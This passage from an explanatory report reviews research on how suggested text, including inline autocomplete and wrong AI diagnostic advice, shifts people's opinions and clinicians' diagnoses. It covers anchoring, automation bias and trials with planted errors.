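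### Five explanations for the change of mind

The three steps describe what writers do. They don't explain why a person's own view should move afterwards, as it did in both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments. Psychologists have at least five candidates, and each makes different predictions:

- New information. The suggestion contains a fact or an argument that the writer lacked. A plain list of the same arguments should then work about as well, and people who know the subject should move less.
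- Self-perception. People work out what they think partly by noticing what they do, so a writer who has accepted praise of social media concludes that she must approve of it. The shift should grow with the amount of text accepted, and should be largest in people with no firm view.
- Cognitive dissonance. Having written something she disagrees with, the writer feels uncomfortable, and changes her view to get rid of the discomfort. Only people who wrote against their own opinion should move, and they should move most if they felt free to refuse.
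- Biased scanning. The suggestion sends the writer looking through her memory for examples that support it, and the lopsided collection she gathers persuades her. Someone who rejects the words could still move, provided they set her thinking along the same lines.
- Defaults. Accepting the ready-made option is easier than composing another. The effect should shrink when accepting takes more effort, and it should be clearer in the text than in people's views.

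Self-perception and defaults don't easily explain why some people who accepted no suggestions shifted their views anyway, since both seem to require an accepted suggestion. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the 2026 researchers' explanation that users in effect write the biased views themselves. For people who accepted nothing, this could be true only if the text they typed unaided had already shifted towards the assistant's side. Biased scanning predicts that shift, and the raised odds in self-typed text are consistent with it.

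Evidence from 2023 gives some support to the self-perception explanation, because the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions. But people who already agreed with the model also accepted more suggestions, so this evidence can't separate the effect of accepting them from the effect of already agreeing.

Some interviewees did get new ideas from the assistant. One said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have occurred to them without it. But new information doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because in a 2026 study, people who read a fixed list of the model's arguments changed their views less than people who saw suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues add that arguments should persuade gradually, whereas the posts in their experiment favored the assistant's position from the first sentence. That evidence seems weaker, because a first sentence may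 contain accepted text and so may not show what the writer believed by then.

Information probably matters more for professionals than for people writing about social media. Among participants in the 2023 study who disagreed with the model, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise, although it knew nothing about them. A hospital tool may have the patient's whole record. If it suggests "musculoskeletal" because of an old entry that the doctor hasn't read, moving towards that view is a sensible response to evidence. But the grey word looks the same when no evidence supports it.

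The best evidence on dissonance does not involve writing software. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse, told others to go ahead, and had a third group write about unrelated policies. Arguing for the unpopular policy made students slightly more favourable to it. Compared with the third group, those free to refuse were 0.26 standard deviations more favourable straight after writing, and 0.31 more favourable when measured as change from an earlier session.

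Reminding students that they could decline made almost no difference to their opinion of the fee rise, although it did make them feel freer. They rated their freedom to decline at 6.5 out of 9, against 4.4 for students who got the instruction. Students who argued for the fee rise felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the third group. But among those free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to the fee rise afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

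Vaidis and colleagues point out that a version of the theory in which inconsistency alone is enough could survive these results. They also think the writers' discomfort counts against self-perception, which doesn't involve discomfort. This argument isn't decisive, because someone can feel uncomfortable while writing and still infer an opinion from what she wrote. After answering critics, the same team concluded in Sleegers et al. (2024), *When replication fails*, that there are substantial concerns about the reliability of this kind of experiment.

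Dissonance is also hard to apply to inline suggestions because writers mostly accept what they agree with, so they have little to feel uncomfortable about. The fee experiment's basic finding still carries over. Arguing one side shifts people's views by about a quarter of a standard deviation, even with no assistant involved. The 2023 shift in writers' views was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The topics and tasks differ too much for this similarity to prove anything, but an assistant may shift views partly by getting people to argue a side.

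Biased scanning accounts for more of these findings than the other explanations do, though nobody has observed it directly in people using suggestions, and the older evidence is mixed. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* reports two experiments on whether paying people more to argue against their own view would make them attend more to arguments for the other side. The higher pay changed neither which arguments they attended to nor what they came to believe. Time did seem to affect their attention. People who could hear only half of the material concentrated on arguments for the side they had to defend, while people with time for all of it went first to arguments for their own. If that holds for suggestions, a hurried doctor would be more likely than an unhurried one to search only for evidence that fits the suggested word.

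Biased scanning also implies that some people should move away from the assistant's view. The interviewees who wanted to argue back also searched their memories, but for reasons the suggestion was wrong. An average shift towards the assistant's view could hide a minority who moved away from it.

No experiment has isolated any of the five explanations. Jakesch and colleagues say they cannot establish the mechanism, and Bhat and colleagues describe their own work as "not strictly causal". Several explanations could well apply to the same writer at once. One way to start separating them would be to show everyone the same suggestions but disable the Tab key for a random half. If the people who couldn't accept suggestions shifted just as far, neither defaults nor self-perception based on acceptance would be necessary to explain the shift. Making suggestions harder to accept would then do little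 good, because a doctor would be influenced just by reading them.

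## How text already in the record shapes a clinician's diagnosis

Doctors were reading other people's conclusions long before software could suggest text as they typed. A triage nurse types the reason for a visit, a family doctor names a likely disease in a referral letter, and yesterday's note already contains a diagnosis. Researchers have measured how some of this text affects the doctors who read it. Their subjects were practising clinicians and doctors in training, who resemble the doctor in the chest pain example far more than people writing about social media do. However, the text came from colleagues, researchers or simple programs rather than generative AI, and participants could not insert it with a keypress.

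### Premature closure and the problem of hindsight

The idea that doctors stop thinking too early owes much to *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which reviewed 100 cases in which specialists in adult medicine had got a diagnosis wrong. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of them involved an injury, including 33 deaths.

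The researchers read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. They attributed seven cases to bad luck alone and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, or nearly six per case. Organisational faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74%. Premature closure was the most common cause, while lack of knowledge was an uncommon one.

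More recent reviews support the same conclusion. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, clinicians reviewed, in random order, the records of 347 patients admitted to five Swiss hospitals in 2022. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients (15%). In 40 of these patients, the treating doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. This category is broader than premature closure because it includes doctors who kept an open mind but never thought of the right disease.

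Reviewers know how each case ended, and this affects how many biases they find in it. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and identify the cognitive biases in each from a list. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases per case when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a right one. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement scores from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

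Graber and colleagues also studied only errors. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a muscle strain after two minutes may have stopped considering alternatives just as early, but a review like theirs would not include her case. So we know that premature closure is common among wrong diagnoses, but not how much it raises the chance of one. These reviews also don't show how often the doctor took the first diagnosis from something she had read.

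Watching doctors treat simulated patients avoids some of this. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* reports on 67 sessions with interns, who reached the right diagnosis in 57. Anchoring was associated with premature closure and slower diagnosis. The size of the delay is unclear, since the published estimate lies outside its own confidence interval. Someone still has to decide what counts as anchoring, which the 37 physicians could not agree on.

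### When the triage note names heart failure

A better approach is to compare what doctors do after reading different words, rather than study their thoughts. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) did this using records of 108,019 visits to American veterans' emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had a diagnosis of congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and had come in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill.

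Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a reason for the visit based on what the patient reported. In 4.1% of visits, the entry mentioned heart failure, for example "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure) instead of "SOB". Every patient in the study had heart failure, so the mention added little to what was already in the record.

Ly and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and several risk factors for clots. They also compared visits to the same doctor with each other, so that differences in caution between doctors would not distort the result.

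| | Triage entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test, among patients tested | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Doctor ordered the usual blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Doctor diagnosed a lung clot during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Patient had a lung clot diagnosis within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

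Doctors tested for clots about a third less often when the nurse's entry named heart failure, and they tested for heart failure more often. Over the following month, clots turned up about as often in these patients as in the others, as the last row shows. If nurses had mentioned heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have a clot, fewer should have turned up. Ly and colleagues conclude that doctors had anchored on heart failure and found some of the clots late.

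The evidence on testing is much stronger than the evidence on late diagnosis. The entry mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, and doctors tested for a clot in roughly 360 of them. At the other group's rate they would have tested in about 590, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But before adjustment, only 0.05% of these patients, or about two people, had a clot diagnosed during the visit, compared with about 11 at the other group's rate. The 30-day comparison is also imprecise. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 points more, on a base of 1.1%. Doctors also can't diagnose a clot they never test for, so some may be missing from both counts.

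The triage entries were not assigned at random. Patients whose entry mentioned heart failure had had the condition longer, had spent more time in hospital with it, and were less likely to have had cancer or an earlier clot. The analysis adjusted for those differences, but the data did not include swollen legs, coughing up blood, or what the nurse knew about a regular patient. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the doctor the same, so the doctor may be responding to the patient rather than to the triage entry.

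Whether this counts as anchoring is also debatable. In the classic experiments, the anchor was a number from a wheel of fortune, which carried no information. A nurse's entry carries some, and a doctor who tests less because the patient recognises the feeling of an old illness may be reasoning well. Two critics of the study, Aberegg and Graham, raised the difference between a number and a diagnosis. Ly and Song (2023), in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, accepted the point and agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

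Ly and colleagues think anchoring accounts for only a small part of delayed diagnoses of lung clots. Their figures support this, since doctors tested fewer than one patient in seven even when the entry did not mention heart failure.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposed diagnosis

Experiments can use random assignment, which hospital records lack, but they replace patients with vignettes (written patient cases). In *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 24 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) read six vignettes, each with a suggested diagnosis. Three suggestions were right and three were wrong. On average, the residents accepted 2.21 of the right ones but rejected only 1.42 of the wrong ones, although they had equal experience with both sets of diseases.

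That result doesn't yet show that the suggestions changed the residents' diagnoses. Perhaps the cases with wrong suggestions were harder, and the residents would have got them wrong without help. The same team's second experiment, reported in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), provides a rough check. The team gave 38 residents eight vignettes, four with a right suggestion and four with a wrong one, and allowed 75 seconds for each. Beforehand, 15 other participants had diagnosed the same cases in the same time with no suggestions.

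Without suggestions, participants named the right disease in 70% of the cases that were later shown with a right suggestion, and in 82% of those later shown with a wrong one. In the main experiment, residents accepted 80% of the right suggestions and, judging by the paper's average scores, rejected about 59% of the wrong ones. So a right suggestion raised accuracy by perhaps 10 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by more than 20. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis should have been easier than naming the right one, since you can see that a disease doesn't fit without knowing what does. The groups were small and the two tasks differed, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. The paper's text gives 52% as the share of wrong suggestions that residents accepted, but its average scores imply 41%.

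The second experiment mainly tested whether doctors accept more wrong suggestions after a run of right ones, since most suggestions in ordinary practice are right. Van den Berge and colleagues expected that they would. Half the residents saw four right suggestions first and half saw the wrong ones first, but the order made no significant difference. If anything, residents rejected slightly more wrong suggestions after seeing the right ones. But four cases at 75 seconds each amount to only five minutes of experience, and doctors who have used a reliable tool for six months may behave differently, which this experiment didn't test.

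*Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* reports 39 answers to each of six cases, some with a correct diagnosis in the referral question, some with a wrong one and some with none. Participants were right 47% of the time with no suggestion, 59% with a correct one and 56% with a wrong one. The differences were not statistically significant, and accuracy was no lower with a wrong suggestion than with none.

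Results varied widely between cases. In one, half the participants given the right diagnosis got the answer, compared with about one in six given no suggestion. In another, everyone without a suggestion was right, but only 69% of those given the right diagnosis agreed with it. Each of these percentages is based on only 11 to 16 answers, so much of the variation is probably chance. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that every wrong diagnosis on the page pulls the reader towards it. The reader may also doubt it and think harder, or, as the 69% suggests, doubt a correct one.

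The format of the answer may also matter. Van den Berge and colleagues asked residents whether they agreed with a diagnosis they were shown, and people who write with inline suggestions tend to ask themselves the same question. A doctor who has to write her own diagnosis on a blank line is not prompted to agree with one.

### Printed readings, copied notes and preset quantities

Electrocardiogram machines, which trace the heart's electrical activity, commonly print their own interpretation at the top of the sheet. This is the oldest widespread case of a computer giving doctors a written diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which computer readings of this kind mistakenly reported atrial fibrillation, and the harm extended to patients' treatment, which a vignette study cannot show.

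But the printed words may have misled clinicians in fewer than the quarter of cases where they accepted the mistake, because some might have misread the same tracing with the words covered. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group who saw the tracing that way. Clinicians rejected the mistake in the other three quarters of cases, but the evidence against it was directly below the words on the same sheet, where a trained reader could check it in seconds. The word "musculoskeletal" has no such evidence beside it. To find out whether it is wrong, the emergency doctor has to order a test, and the word may lead her not to order one.

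Record systems let a doctor copy yesterday's note into today's, so the same diagnosis can appear throughout a hospital stay. "Possible pneumonia" may become "pneumonia" on the second day. By the fourth, a new doctor may mistake four matching notes for four separate opinions, when one tired colleague made the diagnosis on the first night and three others copied it.

The facts in an old note may not help a clinician challenge the diagnosis it records. For *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues watched 34 British general practitioners (GPs) consult with actors playing patients. When the doctors used their normal record system, 73.5% wrote nothing until the end of the consultation. The researchers warn that notes written this way may favour facts that fit the final diagnosis, because doctors remember those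 better or want to justify their decision. A later reader would then find a diagnosis and observations that seem to confirm it.

Inline suggestions could lengthen the chain of copied diagnoses. A tool that completes a letter from the patient's record, as the one at Freiburg does, may suggest the old diagnosis in new words, and a doctor who accepts it adds another copy that doesn't look copied. It is hard to tell from records alone how much copied text steers doctors, because the earlier diagnosis is usually correct and two notes that agree may both be right.

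Preset quantities in order forms affect the treatment and can leave the diagnosis unchanged. A surgeon who accepts the preset number of doses has not changed her mind about what is wrong with the patient. The defaults described earlier also had a far larger effect on orders for a routine blood count than on opioid prescriptions, perhaps because a doctor who has merely forgotten to order a count has no preference for the default to overcome, whereas most doctors have a habit when they prescribe painkillers. A diagnosis is more like a painkiller prescription, so a designer should not expect a suggested word to have as much effect as the strongest defaults.

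### Lists that made general practitioners more accurate

The best-designed trials in this literature found that ready-made text helped, whereas in the studies described so far it mostly did harm or had little effect. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) argued in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that computer advice on diagnosis had disappointed for decades because it came too late. Doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those hypotheses shape what they ask and how they interpret the answers. The usual program gives advice only after the doctor has finished asking questions, and only if she thinks to consult it. In one children's clinic, junior doctors did so about 2% of the time.

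The researchers randomly assigned 297 GPs to one of three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, asking questions through a screen while a researcher on the telephone supplied the answers. In every case, an illness more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had angina, a heart condition, which could be mistaken for musculoskeletal pain.

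The control group worked without help. The early group read a short description of the patient and then saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. The lists had an average of 17 entries, in random order, and always included the correct diagnosis. Each list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and the GPs had to confirm that they had read it. The late group asked their questions, entered a diagnosis and a plan, and only then saw a list of the diseases their questions had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their answer.

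GPs in the control group were right 63% of the time, those with the early list 69%, and those with the late list 65%. Only the early list's advantage over the control group was statistically significant. Doctors would need to see the early list for about 17 patients like these to get one more diagnosis right, although the data are compatible with any number from 9 to 146. The benefit did not vary detectably with the GP's experience or the difficulty of the case.

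A second trial supports this result, which would be weak evidence alone because its interval is so wide. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 150 doctors in Greece and found a somewhat larger effect. In the combined data from both countries, an early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 40%.

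The study with actors then put the list into a working record system. When a GP typed the reason for the visit, a list of 16 to 22 diagnoses appeared, with the common ones first. Each GP saw six patients without the list and, on a later day, six others with it. They recorded the right diagnosis in 49.5% of consultations without the list and 58.3% with it, and the share of patients they managed appropriately rose from 59% to 66%. Consultations with the list took less than a minute longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the list always came second, practice might explain some of the gain, but accuracy did not improve significantly from the first patient to the last within either session.

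All this is good evidence that text on a screen can steer doctors towards the right diagnosis, but the conditions were favourable. The right diagnosis was on every list, which no real system can guarantee. In the British and Greek trials it was also always the less obvious one, so a reminder of other possibilities was almost certain to help. In an ordinary surgery, most chest pain that looks like a strained muscle is caused by one, and a list might occasionally lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. The trials were not designed to measure how often that would happen.

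Although the early list helped, doctors who saw the late list rarely changed their first answer in either country. The late list showed them diseases they had not excluded, and they had time to ask more questions. This is cleaner evidence of premature closure than reviews of past errors provide, because the researchers had fixed the right answer before any doctor saw the case.

### Why a list may act differently from a single answer

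Doctors saw both the heart failure entry and the early list at the start, before they had asked any questions. The entry was associated with less testing for the alternative diagnosis, while the list helped doctors find it. Timing alone can't explain this difference, so it must come from something in what the doctors read.

A list of 17 diseases will usually contain the right one, which is less likely with a single suggestion. Some of the early list's benefit may come simply from including the right disease, without any difference in how doctors think about lists.

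A doctor who reads a single diagnosis may ask only whether it fits, as in the chest pain example, but one who reads "angina" and "musculoskeletal pain" among 15 others has to ask which fits best. The British and Greek trials also listed the diagnoses in random order, so the order did not favour any of them. GPs in these trials still had to enter a diagnosis themselves, whereas a doctor can accept an inline suggestion as the diagnosis by pressing a key.

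The measurements don't support the idea that a list works by making doctors less sure of themselves and more thorough. GPs who saw the early list in the British trial did not ask detectably more questions or take detectably longer, and in the study with actors, doctors were slightly more certain of their diagnoses with the list than without it (8.0 against 7.6 on a ten-point scale).

A simpler explanation is that the list makes the doctor think of the right disease while she is still deciding what to ask. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPs thought aloud as they worked. Those who did not mention cancer after reading the first short description were less likely to diagnose it at the end. If this explanation is right, a doctor can reach a better diagnosis with the same number of questions because she is testing better possibilities.

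A list of 17 plausible diagnoses will nearly always include the doctor's first guess, and she may mistake that for confirmation. The rise in certainty is consistent with this, although doctors who are right more often also have good reason to be more certain. None of these trials compared a long list with a single suggestion on the same cases, so they can't separate the effect of the list's coverage from the other explanations. Later trials with AI advice tested the effect of a single wrong answer.

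The inline suggestion in the chest pain case appears between the two moments that Kostopoulou and colleagues tested. By the time the doctor types "chest pain, likely", she has taken the history and examined the man, so the suggestion comes much later than the early list did. But unlike the late group, she has not yet committed to a diagnosis in writing. If she has privately made up her mind, the suggestion will probably have little effect, right or wrong, judging by the GPs who ignored the late list. If she paused because she was undecided, it could affect her much as an early suggestion would, though it names one disease instead of 17.

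## What wrong diagnostic advice from AI does to clinicians

Language models and other AI programs can offer a doctor a single diagnosis while she works on a case. Researchers have tested what happens when that diagnosis is wrong, either by planting errors in the advice or by using a program that made its own. Most participants were practising clinicians, although one series of experiments used students and online volunteers. The advice appeared in a chat, a label or a panel beside the case, never inline where the clinician was typing.

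### Doctors who had learned to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases, and they left the advice unaltered for the rest.

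Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses the doctor had considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps the doctor proposed. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a gap from 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors with unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors given the planted errors.

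These averages include the three cases in which the advice was the same for everyone. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where they appeared.

That loss may not all be steering, because the trial had no group working without AI. If a doctor would score 75% alone, 85% with correct advice and 65% with wrong advice, the gap between the two kinds of advice would be 20 points, but the wrong advice would lower her score by only 10. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 doctors, examined whether access to a model improves the reasoning of doctors with AI training. Its participants were different, so we can't simply subtract one result from the other.

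Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research. The advice could hardly have misled doctors who never opened it, so the effect on those who did was probably nearer 20 points than 14. Making the advice optional therefore did not protect the group. It may even have steered the wrong advice to the doctors most likely to accept it, since people presumably ask for advice when they are unsure.

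Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough. Some of the same questions led to a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a behavioural nudge with 72 doctors.

### A model that mistook old age for pneumonia

An earlier trial did measure how well clinicians performed without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The trial ran in 2022 and early 2023 and used an AI that interpreted chest X-rays, a much narrower tool than a current language model.

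Every vignette described a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem. The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and X-ray, then judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. They had no AI help on the first two cases, and 73.0% of their judgments were correct.

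The next six cases came with an AI model's ratings of the same diseases. For three of them the researchers used a model they had trained to be reasonably accurate, and for the other three, models they had deliberately biased. One of these rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their unaided level, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Tiredness can't easily explain the fall, because the same clinicians improved with the accurate model in the same part of the session.

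Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured map laid over the X-ray to show which areas had most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these maps, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The model rated pneumonia as likely, and the map highlighted bone instead of lung because low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so the map gave clinicians a good reason to ignore the rating, but some diagnosed pneumonia anyway.

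With the maps, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The improvement of 2.3 points over the version without maps was not statistically significant, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations might therefore undo more than half the damage, but the trial gives no good reason to rely on them.

Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician can read the model's rating in a second, but a map of this kind takes more work because it shows only where the model found its evidence. The clinician must notice that the colour is on the bones, guess that the model is detecting age, and conclude that its rating is weak evidence about the lungs.

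A written explanation would be easier to follow than a picture, but that could make it more persuasive when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. American regulators have asked developers to show a model's reasoning so that clinicians can review it. This works only if clinicians can tell good reasoning from bad, and the Michigan result suggests that they often can't, at least when the explanation is a picture.

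### How far a number pulls a pathologist

When a doctor records a wrong diagnosis that an AI suggested, we can't tell whether she adopted it outright or started from it and adjusted too little. The two are easier to separate when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most of them specialists with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a reliable genetic test.

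The participants first made their estimates alone. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI program's estimate on the screen. The program, a real cell detector, was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In both rounds, participants had a ten-second limit on half the images.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. They counted readings in which a participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25%, but the participant switched after seeing an AI figure on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 readings, or about 7%. In another 29 readings, a correct AI figure moved someone from the wrong side to the right one. Although the AI's figures brought estimates closer to the truth on average, they moved slightly more readings to the wrong side of the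 threshold than to the right one. A tool can therefore reduce the average error and still worsen decisions that depend on a cut-off.

The 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone in this way. When the AI was wrong, participants must have followed it more than 7% of the time.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much weight the participants gave to their own first estimate and how much to the AI's figure:

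second estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's figure

Suppose a pathologist estimates 20% on her own and the AI's estimate is 40%. Without the constant, the formula predicts a second estimate of about 29%. She has moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate, and may well think it is too high, but she has still crossed the 25% threshold. So the researchers' count of automation bias probably includes people who were pulled towards the AI's answer without adopting it.

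Giving the AI a weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues say it is generally rational to move about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. It is more worrying that participants also moved towards the AI's figure, though less, when it was further from the truth than their own.

The time limit strengthened anchoring but did not make automation bias more frequent:

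| With the AI's figure on screen | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the participant's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Readings that followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those readings, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error in all readings, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |

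The larger errors under time pressure are based on 19 readings in each column, so they may be due to chance. A ten-second countdown is also an odd way to simulate a busy day, when the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked at how experience and confidence related to how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). This measure can't separate the two biases. Across four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, each step up was associated with 0.06 less movement. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates also moved slightly less. Those who were more confident while using the AI moved more, but this doesn't show that confidence made them rely on it, because agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident.

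The experiment lacks an important comparison because nobody estimated the same images twice without AI. Experts often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and each expert's estimates probably vary from week to week, so some of the 38 readings might have crossed the threshold without any advice.

### Experience protects people only partly

Experienced radiologists also resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but many still follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

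When the AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell less among the most experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents against automation bias. The size of that effect is uncertain because the study had only 20 residents, who read written descriptions of scans instead of the images.

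### Errors that continue after the advice stops

A tool may affect people's judgment even when they aren't using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this on students and online volunteers with no medical training, which the task didn't require. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of dark and light cells. For half of them, more dark cells than light ones meant that the patient was ill, and for the other half it meant the opposite.

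Some participants also saw an AI's label, "positive" or "negative", above the image. The label was right for every mixture of cells except 40% dark and 60% light, for which it was always wrong. People could see the correct answer themselves, and those without AI labels misjudged only about 5% to 7% of these images.

In the first experiment, 169 psychology students each judged ten of the misleading images mixed in with 50 others. Those with AI got an average of 2.21 of the ten wrong, compared with 0.69 for those without it. The second experiment, with 199 online volunteers, added a second round without AI. People who had used AI in the first round misjudged 35% of the misleading images with its labels and 18% after the labels were removed. People who had never seen the labels misjudged 5% in the second round. The former AI users also tended to apply the AI's mistaken verdict to new images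 that had equal numbers of dark and light cells and therefore no correct answer.

In the third experiment, with 197 volunteers, judging alone first did not protect people. Those who began without AI misjudged 7% of the misleading images, then 37% once the labels appeared. Those who began with the labels also misjudged 37%, then 33% without them, a decrease that was not statistically significant. About 81% of the participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, which means many must have followed it while knowing it was fallible.

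The volunteers who judged alone first practised on one set of images, then saw the AI's labels on another. Each label appeared at the same moment as its image, so they never had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. The result therefore suggests that general practice without AI offers little protection, but it doesn't show whether committing to an answer on each case would help. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave a first or a second opinion.

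Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the lasting errors. People may have stopped looking carefully while the AI was on and been slow to start again, a problem that should fade within a session. Or they may have learned the AI's rule in place of the correct one, which could last. The volunteers were judging coloured cells a few minutes after the labels disappeared, so we don't know whether trained doctors, who also have colleagues and test results to correct them, would keep a program's errors for months.

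If clinicians do pick up a tool's habits, their unaided judgment is no longer independent of it. A hospital that switched off the tool for a week and saw no change in diagnoses might conclude that the tool had never steered anyone, even though the staff had learned to make the same mistakes.

### How often the advice is wrong

The researchers made wrong advice common in these experiments to get enough errors to study. It appeared in half the cases for the misled group in Pakistan, half the AI-assisted cases in the American trial and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. A trial with a far more accurate program had a very different result.

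In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou diagnose 658 cases of lung tissue twice, once with their program's prediction and once without. The readings were four weeks apart, in random order. The pathologists were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% of the time with AI. They were wrong alone but right with AI in 477 of the 5,264 pairs of readings (9.1%), and right alone but wrong with AI in 32 (0.6%).

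The pathologists missed most of the program's mistakes. It was wrong in only 120 readings (2.3%), but in 93 of those (77.5%) the final diagnosis matched its wrong answer. That rate is as high as any in the trials with planted errors. Guo and colleagues say that harm stayed low because the program was so accurate.

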